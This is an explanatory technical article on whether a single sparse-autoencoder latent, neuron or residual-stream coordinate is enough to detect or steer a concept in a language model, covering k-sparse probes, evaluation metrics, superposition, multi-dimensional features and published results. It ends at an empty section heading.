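# Is one feature dimension enough to detect and steer a concept? Evidence from k-sparse probes on sparse autoencoders

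## What the question means and how it is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Researchers call each entry a latent and hope that each latent stands for one concept. A concept here is a property of text or images that a person has defined and labelled, such as "is in French". If each latent does stand for one concept, a person could check one number to tell whether a concept is present in the model's activity, and change that number to alter what the model writes.

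Whether one dimension is enough depends on whether it is used to detect a concept or to steer the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that fires (has a value above zero) on text about Italy. It is number 50817 of about 131,000 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and on its own it separates Italian examples from the rest almost without error. Someone might use such a latent to flag text about Italy, or might increase its value to make the model write about Italy when the prompt concerns something else. The paper measured detection, and a good result there doesn't show whether the latent can also steer the model.

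### Neurons, coordinates and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers, with each layer taking its input from the stream and adding its output back. Each entry of the vector is a residual-stream coordinate. The vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 coordinates in the models for which *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides a public collection of SAEs.

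Neurons live somewhere else, inside the feed-forward (MLP) layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the operation of such a layer on the stream $h$ as

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g(hW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries of $g(hW_{\text{in}})$ are the neurons.

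Some papers also call residual-stream coordinates neurons, but the two differ in an important way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens. If we rotate the embedding space and undo the rotation in the weights that use it, the model is identical except that its coordinates are entirely different. The paper puts the residual stream in the same class, so there is no obvious reason why a single coordinate should mean anything. Neurons cannot be rotated this way because $g$ acts on each entry separately. This encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. The argument about coordinates is slightly too strong. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single units between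 pairs of models and found an average correlation of 0.27 with the native coordinates, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was tiny but appeared in all 12 pairs.

A direction is any vector in the activation space, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", and it usually spans many coordinates. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how much of that direction the activation contains. A model may store more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, so there may be no rotation of the space that gives every concept its own axis. Researchers therefore try to find a list of directions that is longer than the number of dimensions.

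### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The basic design, in the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into latents $z$, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

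$$\hat h = b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each latent has two directions. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which determines what makes the latent fire. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Gao and colleagues start training with the two sets of directions equal, but the equations don't require them to stay equal.

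Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

that is, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. The penalty does most of the interesting work. Without it, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the network could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything; with too much of it, information goes missing. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, setting the others to zero. In neither version do labels enter the training. Nobody tells the SAE about Italy, and if a latent for Italy turns up, it does so because it helped to rebuild activations cheaply.

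An SAE's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number that are nonzero for one activation. The Qwen Team trained SAEs with a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 50 or 100 on a Qwen model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. At an L0 of 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on average. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

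### The k-sparse probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. A dense probe may use every coordinate. A k-sparse probe, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed for the neurons of language models, may use at most k units, and later work applies it to latents in the same way. (This k has nothing to do with the k of a TopK autoencoder, which counts the latents that may be active and not those that a classifier may consult.)

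The procedure starts with labelled examples, and the choice of examples limits what the probe can distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues consider a probe for "is a politician". If all the examples are people, some of them politicians, the probe cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for politics in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for people. A probe can also rely on accidental differences between the classes. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to tell machine-written text from human text, and a latent that fires mainly on punctuation scores well because the machine-written samples more often end in a full stop. Researchers must also choose where in the text to take the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token of each example, when the model has processed the whole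 text. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes average over a span of tokens instead, but the average no longer distinguishes a unit for French nouns from one for French verbs.

Next comes the selection of the k units. Trying all subsets is hopeless except for very small k: a width of 131,000 already allows more than eight billion pairs. The usual shortcut scores units one at a time by the difference in their mean value between the two classes,

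$$s_i = \left|\,\bar z_i^{\,\text{positive}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{negative}}\right|$$

and keeps the k highest. This is fast and somewhat crude. Two latents that fire on exactly the same examples will both rank high, although the second adds nothing to the first. Another method trains a logistic regression on all the units with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the units with the largest remaining weights. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also run an optimisation that provably finds the best subset, after a first cut by mean difference.

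An exhaustive search takes little compute when k = 1. Gao and colleagues fit a separate one-variable logistic regression to every latent and keep the latent with the lowest error. In easy cases, the choice of selection method hardly matters. *A is for Absorption* (2024) selected latents that detect the first letter of a word, using either L1 weights or the similarity between a latent's encoder direction and a dense probe, and got nearly identical results. When shortcuts replace exhaustive search for larger k, a good score shows that k units suffice, but a poor score may only mean that the selection missed a better set.

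On the chosen set $S$ one then trains a fresh logistic regression,

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For k = 1 this amounts to a cut-off on a single latent. Last comes a test on examples that played no part in selection or training. The step is indispensable, since among 131,000 latents some will separate a small training set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues kept at least 100 test examples for every dataset, and about 1,900 on average.

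### Scores and saturation

Gurnee and colleagues report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the true positives that it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts concern Italy, and the probe flags 80 texts, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in F1. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French in general.

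Kantamneni and colleagues use AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no cut-off, and for k = 1 it depends only on how the latent orders the examples. But it can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. A probe that catches 95% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives has an excellent AUC, but if one text in a hundred is positive, about five of every six alarms are false. An F1 of 0.9 therefore means something quite different from an AUC of 0.9, so studies that report F1 cannot be compared directly with studies that report AUC.

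To ask how many units a concept needs, one repeats the whole procedure for a series of values of k and looks for saturation. If $A(k)$ is the test score with k units and $\varepsilon$ a margin fixed in advance, the saturation point is

$$k^* = \min\{\,k : A(k) \ge \max_{j} A(j) - \varepsilon\,\}$$

the smallest k whose score lies within the margin of the best. The margin matters more than one might expect. Imagine AUCs of 0.90, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.955 at k = 1, 4, 16 and 128. With a margin of 0.01 the concept saturates at 16 latents, with 0.02 at four, and with 0.06 a single latent is "enough". Nor does saturation mean that the probe has found everything there is to find. The curve may flatten well below the score of a dense probe on the same activations, in which case further latents have stopped helping but the model still holds usable information that the selected latents do not supply.

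### Steering with a latent

Detection leaves the model alone. Steering changes an activation while the model runs, and its basic form is a single addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction of the chosen latent and $\alpha$ is the strength. The model then continues its computation from $h'$. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the latent's direction and a negative one suppresses it. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then replied in English.

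The right $\alpha$ depends on the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales $d$ to length 1 and sets the strength based on the typical length of the residual-stream vector, which was about 1,577 in the Qwen model it studied and 35 in the Llama model. A push of length 10 is therefore substantial in the Llama model but negligible in the Qwen model. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that too small an $\alpha$ has no useful effect and too large a one makes the output repetitive. Because a hard push in any direction may disturb a model, *Steering grids* compares its latents with random directions.

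### Three claims about one unit

Claims that one latent "represents" Italy often combine three separate claims. The weakest is that the latent detects Italy. A k = 1 probe tests this, but only for the kind of text in the test set. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues report a latent that detects the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but does not fire at all on the French translation.

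A much stronger claim is that the latent carries all of the model's information about Italy. Even a perfect detection score cannot establish this, because other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may carry the same information. The natural test is to subtract the latent's contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation and train a new dense probe on the remainder. If that probe still detects Italy, the latent did not carry all of the information.

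The claim that the latent controls whether the model writes about Italy is independent of both. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do SAE research, defines detection and causal effect separately. The latent's value measures how strongly a text expresses something, while a causal effect shows only when outputs are compared before and after an intervention. The two can diverge because, as the equations show, detection depends on the encoder direction and steering pushes along the decoder direction. The effect of steering also depends on the later layers, which play no part in ordinary SAE training. A latent may therefore detect something that those layers do not use. Conversely, a latent that fires on only a few Italian texts may still have a decoder direction that makes the model write about Rome.

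### One concept per unit, one unit per concept

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. This is a separate property from being sufficient to detect a concept, and neither implies the other. An SAE might have separate monosemantic latents for Italian cities, Italian food and Italian football, and a probe for Italy would then need all three. Conversely, a latent might fire on every mention of Italy and also on chess openings. In a dataset without chess, a probe using only that latent (k = 1) would appear to detect Italy perfectly.

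A k-sparse probe therefore mainly tests the second statement. It tests the first only to the extent that the negative examples happen to rule out other explanations. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that look monosemantic, but they acknowledge that their method cannot show this conclusively. For example, a language model that was given the texts on which the Italy latent fires described the latent as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues think this description is wrong because the latent picks out Italy so well, and they may well be right. But the latent could also respond to both, and a dataset about countries cannot settle that. Testing it would require running the latent on the names of many scientific authors who have nothing to do with Italy.

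## What theory predicts about the number of dimensions

Even if a model stores "is about Italy" as the amount of one fixed direction in its residual stream, a probe on residual-stream coordinates may need hundreds of them to detect the concept, while a probe on latents may need only one. A large k can therefore result from the choice of units rather than from the concept. It can also result from overlap between concepts, or from a concept that is really several concepts or needs more than one dimension. The probe scores can look the same in all these cases.

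### Why one direction is not one coordinate

Researchers call the simple picture the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, credit it to Kiho Park and colleagues and write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of concept $j$ in text $x$ and $w_j$ is its direction. Coordinates don't appear in the formula. A direction with 2,304 equal entries satisfies it just as well as a direction with a single nonzero entry.

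The rotation argument for word embeddings carries over to the rest of the network, and the equation for a feed-forward layer makes it easy to check. Rotate the stream by a matrix $R$, so that $\tilde h = hR$, and replace the layer's weights with $R^\top W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}R$. Because $RR^\top$ is the identity,

$$\tilde h + g(\tilde h R^\top W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}R = \big(h + g(hW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}\big)R$$

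Every neuron has the same value as before, and the output is the old output, rotated. *ARO* (2026) extends the argument to whole transformers. The usual normalisation step rescales the stream according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The model therefore computes the same function as long as the embeddings, all the layers and the output layer share one $R$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for an idealised class of networks, two equivalent models need not share any coordinates.

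Neuron activations cannot be rotated freely. If $g$ is ReLU, it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so researchers say that neurons have a privileged basis. Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons for this reason, and saw no reason other than quirks of optimisation to expect sparsity in the residual stream.

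Those quirks are real but seem to be small. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that when networks differ only in their random starting point, their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation, both in a two-layer toy model and in the small language model Pythia-70m. An SAE from one network failed on another, but a single rotation restored most of its reconstruction quality. However, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes coordinates whose statistics differ systematically from the rest after training, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes such privileged axes to Adam, a common optimiser whose updates depend on the choice of axes. All of these findings can be true, because a few odd coordinates among hundreds would barely affect the statistics of a rotation.

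### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a stream has 2,304 coordinates, each with independent, bell-shaped noise of standard deviation σ (unrelated to the squashing function in the logistic regression). Suppose also that texts about Italy differ from other texts by an average of 6σ along one direction, which is spread evenly over all the coordinates.

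Since √2304 = 48, each coordinate shows a difference of only 6σ/48, or 0.125σ. When a probe adds up k coordinates, the difference grows in proportion to k but the noise only in proportion to √k. The separation, measured against noise of size σ, is therefore

$$6\sigma\sqrt{k/2304}, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because AUC compares two noisy examples.

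| Coordinates used | AUC, evenly spread direction | AUC, randomly oriented direction (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 2,304 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A probe that can choose its coordinates does worst when the direction is spread evenly across them. If the direction is random, some coordinates get a larger share by chance, and the right-hand column shows how much the best ones gain.

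A latent whose encoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept's direction (an angle of about 37 degrees) keeps 4.8σ of the separation and scores above 0.999 on its own. Even a cosine of 0.3 would give about 0.90. ReLU can lower the score slightly, because all the values it sets to zero become ties. If the latent's threshold lay halfway between the two classes, the latent with a cosine of 0.8 would score about 0.996. The comparison somewhat favors the latent, because a k = 1 probe on latents uses one number that the encoder computes from all 2,304 coordinates.

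Real activations break nearly every assumption in this model. Some coordinates are noisier than others, and a selection method that compares raw mean differences may pick a coordinate only because its values are large. The noise is also correlated across coordinates, because much of what counts as noise for Italy comes from the rest of the text, which affects many coordinates together. A coordinate with no information about Italy can therefore still improve a probe by cancelling noise in another. Finally, the formula assumes that the probe's weights are correct, but with 100 examples per class, the sampling error of a mean difference is about 0.14σ, which is larger than the 0.125σ difference to be detected.

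### What superposition adds

A rotation can easily be mistaken for superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts on perpendicular directions that both lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both concepts and looks polysemantic, but rotating back separates them completely. Under the definition they adopt, superposition requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover every concept to a stated accuracy.

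If a latent reads the stream along a direction $v_i$, it gets

$$v_i\cdot h = (v_i\cdot w_i)\,\rho_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(v_i\cdot w_j)\,\rho_j + \text{residual}$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is cross-talk from other concepts. How bad must the cross-talk be? For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, a classical bound says that at least one pair overlaps by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

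or more. With 65,536 concepts in 2,304 dimensions that comes to 0.02. If 50 other concepts are present at equal strength, and each overlaps by 0.02 with a random sign, their cross-talk typically adds up to about 0.14 of the signal. A detector would hardly suffer.

Superposition is therefore a good reason to expect one neuron to fail, but a fairly weak reason to expect one well-aligned latent to fail, as long as few concepts are present at once. However, concept directions in real models may overlap much more than the minimum possible. For example, the directions for Italy and Spain might well be close together. A probe would then benefit from a second latent with a negative weight, which subtracts Spain's contribution from the score for Italy.

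Extreme packing also harms detection less than the recovery of exact values. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, a single dimension stores two yes-or-no concepts as $h = \rho_1 - \rho_2$. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of each concept, no matter how rare the concepts are, while a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. But AUC depends only on ranking, and if each concept occurs independently in 1% of texts, the raw value of $h$ already ranks texts by the first concept with an AUC of about 0.995. However, three concepts at 120 degrees to each other in a plane cancel out when all three are equally strong, and no decoder can then distinguish "all present" from "none present".

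### Unions and intersections

A label that looks like one concept may cover several. Take "is in a Romance language", and imagine test texts divided equally among French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Romanian. Suppose the SAE has a perfectly precise latent for each language and none for the whole family. The French latent fires on a fifth of the positives and on no negatives. It ranks that fifth correctly and ties on the remainder, and a tie counts as half, so

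$$\text{AUC} = 0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.6$$

Three latents give a score of 0.8 and all five give 1. One latent alone scores only slightly better than guessing, even though each is as good as a latent can be.

An intersection is the reverse case. Suppose a concept requires five conditions, and the negatives fall into five equal groups, each failing exactly one condition. Each latent detects one condition, so it fires on every positive and on four fifths of the negatives. One latent again scores 0.6, three score 0.8 and five score 1. The curves are identical at every k, so nobody could tell from them which of the two concepts a probe had found. Precision and recall would separate them at k = 1, because the French latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.2, while a latent for one condition has perfect recall and many false positives.

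Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a region of activation space, the set of activations to which the label applies. A latent in a ReLU autoencoder fires on one side of a flat boundary. It can separate the concept perfectly if and only if the convex hull of the positives doesn't touch the convex hull of the negatives, where a convex hull is the region enclosed by a skin stretched tightly around a set of points. An intersection, meaning a group of latents that must all fire together, can do more because each latent can exclude different negatives. It succeeds if and only if no negatives lie inside or on the hull of the positives. If some do, a probe may need a union, which a weighted sum of latents can also express.

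These theorems describe latents that could exist, but training may not find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on artificial two-dimensional data. For a concept surrounded by others, one latent in a ReLU autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.405 and seven reached 0.887, as the geometry would suggest. But for a concept at the edge of the data, which one latent can separate perfectly, an autoencoder with an L0 of 9 reached an F1 of 0.475 with its best latent and 0.996 with three. It needed three because it had learned a poor set of latents.

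A good score from one latent also does not imply that the concept lies on a line. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent fires only if its activation is among the k largest, so the region where it fires depends on the other latents too. A single TopK latent can therefore fit a shape that no single flat boundary could. This caveat applies to the results of Zhang and colleagues, where one TopK latent gave the best score in the whole sweep for 12 of the 15 image and review concepts tested.

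Zhang and Wang (2026) add in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that having too few latents forces unrelated concepts to share one, while having too many leads to dead latents or to several latents for one concept. How a concept is divided among latents may therefore depend more on the width of the SAE than on the language model.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept that activations are sparse sums of simpler parts but dispute that every part is one-dimensional. Any two lines together span a plane, so they needed a definition that excludes such trivial cases. They call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that don't occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent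 parts, while separate directions for each breed of dog would be parts that don't occur together. They count a representation as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split in either way.

To find such cases, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted them. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined irreducibility score.

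A circle in a plot might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day, set the rest of the activation to its average, and measured how far the answer shifted towards the correct one for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. This is good evidence that the plane containing the circle matters for these questions, although without intervention the models answered only 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, respectively. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable examples, and could not say whether few exist or their method had missed them.

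A probe on a two-dimensional feature may need one latent or three, depending on the label. If the seven days of the week are the corners of a heptagon, a straight line can separate any one day from the rest, or Saturday and Sunday together, so one latent can detect Wednesday and another can detect the weekend. No single line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because the triangle they form overlaps the quadrilateral formed by the other four days. Three latents that must all fire are enough, one for each side of the triangle. A latent for "any day of the week" might need only a third direction, since Engels and colleagues found that the plotted circles also vary in intensity and resemble a cone.

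Researchers disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation a little towards Monday, and "very late" towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that don't refer to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

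This seems convincing for weekdays, whose names are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour for later work. The one-dimensional view still fails for weekdays, because seven points on a circle span a plane, but this account makes them look more like a union of seven sub-concepts in an unusually tidy arrangement.

### How an autoencoder divides a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) generalises the linear representation hypothesis. It models an activation as a sum of contributions from a few concepts. Each contribution is a point on that concept's own manifold, a surface that can be curved, rather than a multiple of a fixed direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

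An SAE can represent such a surface in several ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of latents has directions that span the surface, and all of them are active for every value of the concept. In shattering, many narrow latents each cover one stretch of the surface. In dilution, redundant, overlapping latents represent the surface together. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and reconstructed known surfaces from a growing number of latents. Reconstruction quality levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions that the surfaces occupy, which points to dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, most of the SAEs had latents that fired on years with a particular last digit, alongside others that carried information about the decade.

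Training can reward spreading a circle across many latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle of fixed radius. The loss kept falling until they had added dozens of latents, because each latent could fire on a shorter arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the gains stopped early. Engels and colleagues' circles vary in this way, so Michaud and colleagues left open whether the problem arises in practice. The results from Llama suggest that it does to some extent. A concept with two dimensions may therefore occupy four latents or forty, and saturation at k = 40 would not mean that the concept has 40 dimensions.

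### Which further tests could separate the explanations

The obvious addition to a probe curve is a record of which selected latents fire together. Latents for French, Italian and Spanish rarely fire on the same token, whereas latents for the conditions of an intersection all fire on every positive example. If cross-talk is the problem, the extra latents fire mainly on negative examples and get negative weights.

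Counting how often two latents fire together can mislead, because their concepts may simply appear in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly two latents depend on each other after accounting for their firing rates and all the other latents. Capture should produce mostly positive links, shattering strongly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. In a test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, these links grouped the latents correctly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires given that another does. Similarity between decoder directions did not, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find their circles. The test covered only nine latents, and the disagreement is a reason to try both decoder similarity and measures based on firing.

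Co-activation doesn't distinguish some cases. Latents that divide a circle into arcs exclude each other, as do the latents for French and Italian, and latents that capture a plane fire together, as do the conditions of an intersection. To tell these cases apart, one has to project the activations onto the directions of the selected latents and check whether the concept's values fall in a meaningful order. An intervention like those on the weekday circle can then test whether the model uses that order.

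The geometric test needs richer labels than an ordinary probe does. A yes-or-no label such as "mentions a year" is not enough, because it contains no information about the order of the years. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) proposes a supervised version of the test, which fits a concept's subspace from examples labelled with the concept's actual values. The method assumes that these values are independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for temperatures, since cold weather tends to come with snow.

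## Single neurons, residual-stream coordinates and autoencoder latents compared

Before SAEs became common, researchers who wanted one unit per concept had to look among the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did so in seven Pythia models, open language models from EleutherAI with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for more than 100 concepts, drawn from ten collections. The concepts included token properties such as capitalization and part of speech, document properties such as programming language, and facts about people such as occupation.

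For each concept and layer, they trained a probe on 256 neurons, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron remained. They then took the F1 of the best layer. The best neuron could therefore come from any layer, whereas an SAE usually covers only one.

### Three neurons for one phrase

A language model processes "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such phrases and compared text containing the whole phrase with text containing one of its words next to a different word. For many phrases, they found single neurons that separated the two groups almost perfectly, so judging by a k = 1 probe, one neuron would have seemed enough to detect the phrase.

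They then tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text, and the neurons fired on a great many unrelated word sequences. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven". On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who had read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects the German word for beauty.

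In one layer, three neurons each activate on the phrase "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words appears. Each also responds to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than to the phrase, but the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. Suppose, for illustration, that the phrase raises each neuron to 2, while some unrelated text raises one neuron to 4 and leaves the others at 0. The unrelated text has the higher value on that one neuron, 4 compared with 2, but the phrase has the higher sum, 6 compared with 4.

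This is superposition, but it would look like an intersection in a record of which neurons fire together, because all three fire on every positive example. The unrelated triggers show that it is superposition, but they appear only in text that the probing dataset left out. Gurnee and colleagues think that early layers use superposition heavily. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so thousands of phrases can share neurons without interfering with each other. In their idealised model, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect, but it matches the model's prediction.

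### French, Go and the cost of deleting a neuron

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on nearly every token of French text, of code in the Go programming language, or of documents from the US patent office. For example, many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code. The probes that found these neurons used averages over whole texts, so the researchers also recorded the values on individual tokens, which ruled out the possibility that the French neuron fires only on nouns.

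They also tested whether the model uses these neurons by fixing one at zero on every token and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions got worse in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

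The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, 44 times as many as the smaller model's roughly 12,000, and its effect was 40 times smaller. The similarity of these ratios is probably a coincidence, since it rests on one neuron per model. Still, a neuron can detect French very well even when the model barely depends on it. The larger model presumably has many other neurons that partly serve the same function, and a k-sparse probe will not reveal them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a search for the smallest sufficient set leaves out neurons that are redundant in the dataset, however important they are to the model.

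Even the clean cases have exceptions. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. Whether these count as errors depends on how one defines "French" and "code". Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activity and section titles for the rest. Random negative examples contain so few section titles that firing on them barely lowered the score. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport responded to everything about that sport, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to text about Canada.

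### Larger models do not always need fewer neurons

On average, detecting a concept took fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied widely between kinds of concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew, while detection of parts of speech and compound words barely changed. For some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models concentrated the information in the fewest neurons.

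Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. A larger model can dedicate neurons to rarer concepts, which a small model has to mix or leave out. But it can also split a broad concept across several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting in online posts. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model. This is the union described earlier, so a rising k can mean that the model has learned finer distinctions.

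### Latents against coordinates

Gao and colleagues asked the k = 1 question of SAE latents. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment and the identification of languages, and for each task looked for the latent $i$, weight $w$ and offset $b$ with the lowest cross-entropy loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The loss depends on how much probability the probe gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. On a balanced dataset, a probe that only guesses, giving each label a probability of 0.5, therefore has a loss of 0.69, while a perfect probe's loss approaches zero.

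In GPT-2 small, the best latents from TopK autoencoders generally beat the best latents from ReLU autoencoders, and both did substantially better than the best residual-stream coordinates. Latents also beat coordinates in GPT-4, where scores improved throughout the autoencoder's training even though the training did not use the 61 tasks. Wider autoencoders generally did better. Scores first rose and then fell as more latents were allowed to be active at once. They were worse with 512 active latents, which is not very sparse for a residual stream with 768 coordinates.

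The $z_i$ in the formula is the latent's value before the TopK or ReLU step, so the probe uses a plain dot product with the encoder direction, before any values are set to zero. A latent could do well on this test even if the TopK step later set it to zero on half of the positive examples. The result shows that training finds encoder directions that match many human labels better than the coordinate axes do, but not that the sparse list of active latents, which people normally inspect, contains the same information. Gao and colleagues also caution that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a model to have.

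### Whole distributions instead of best units

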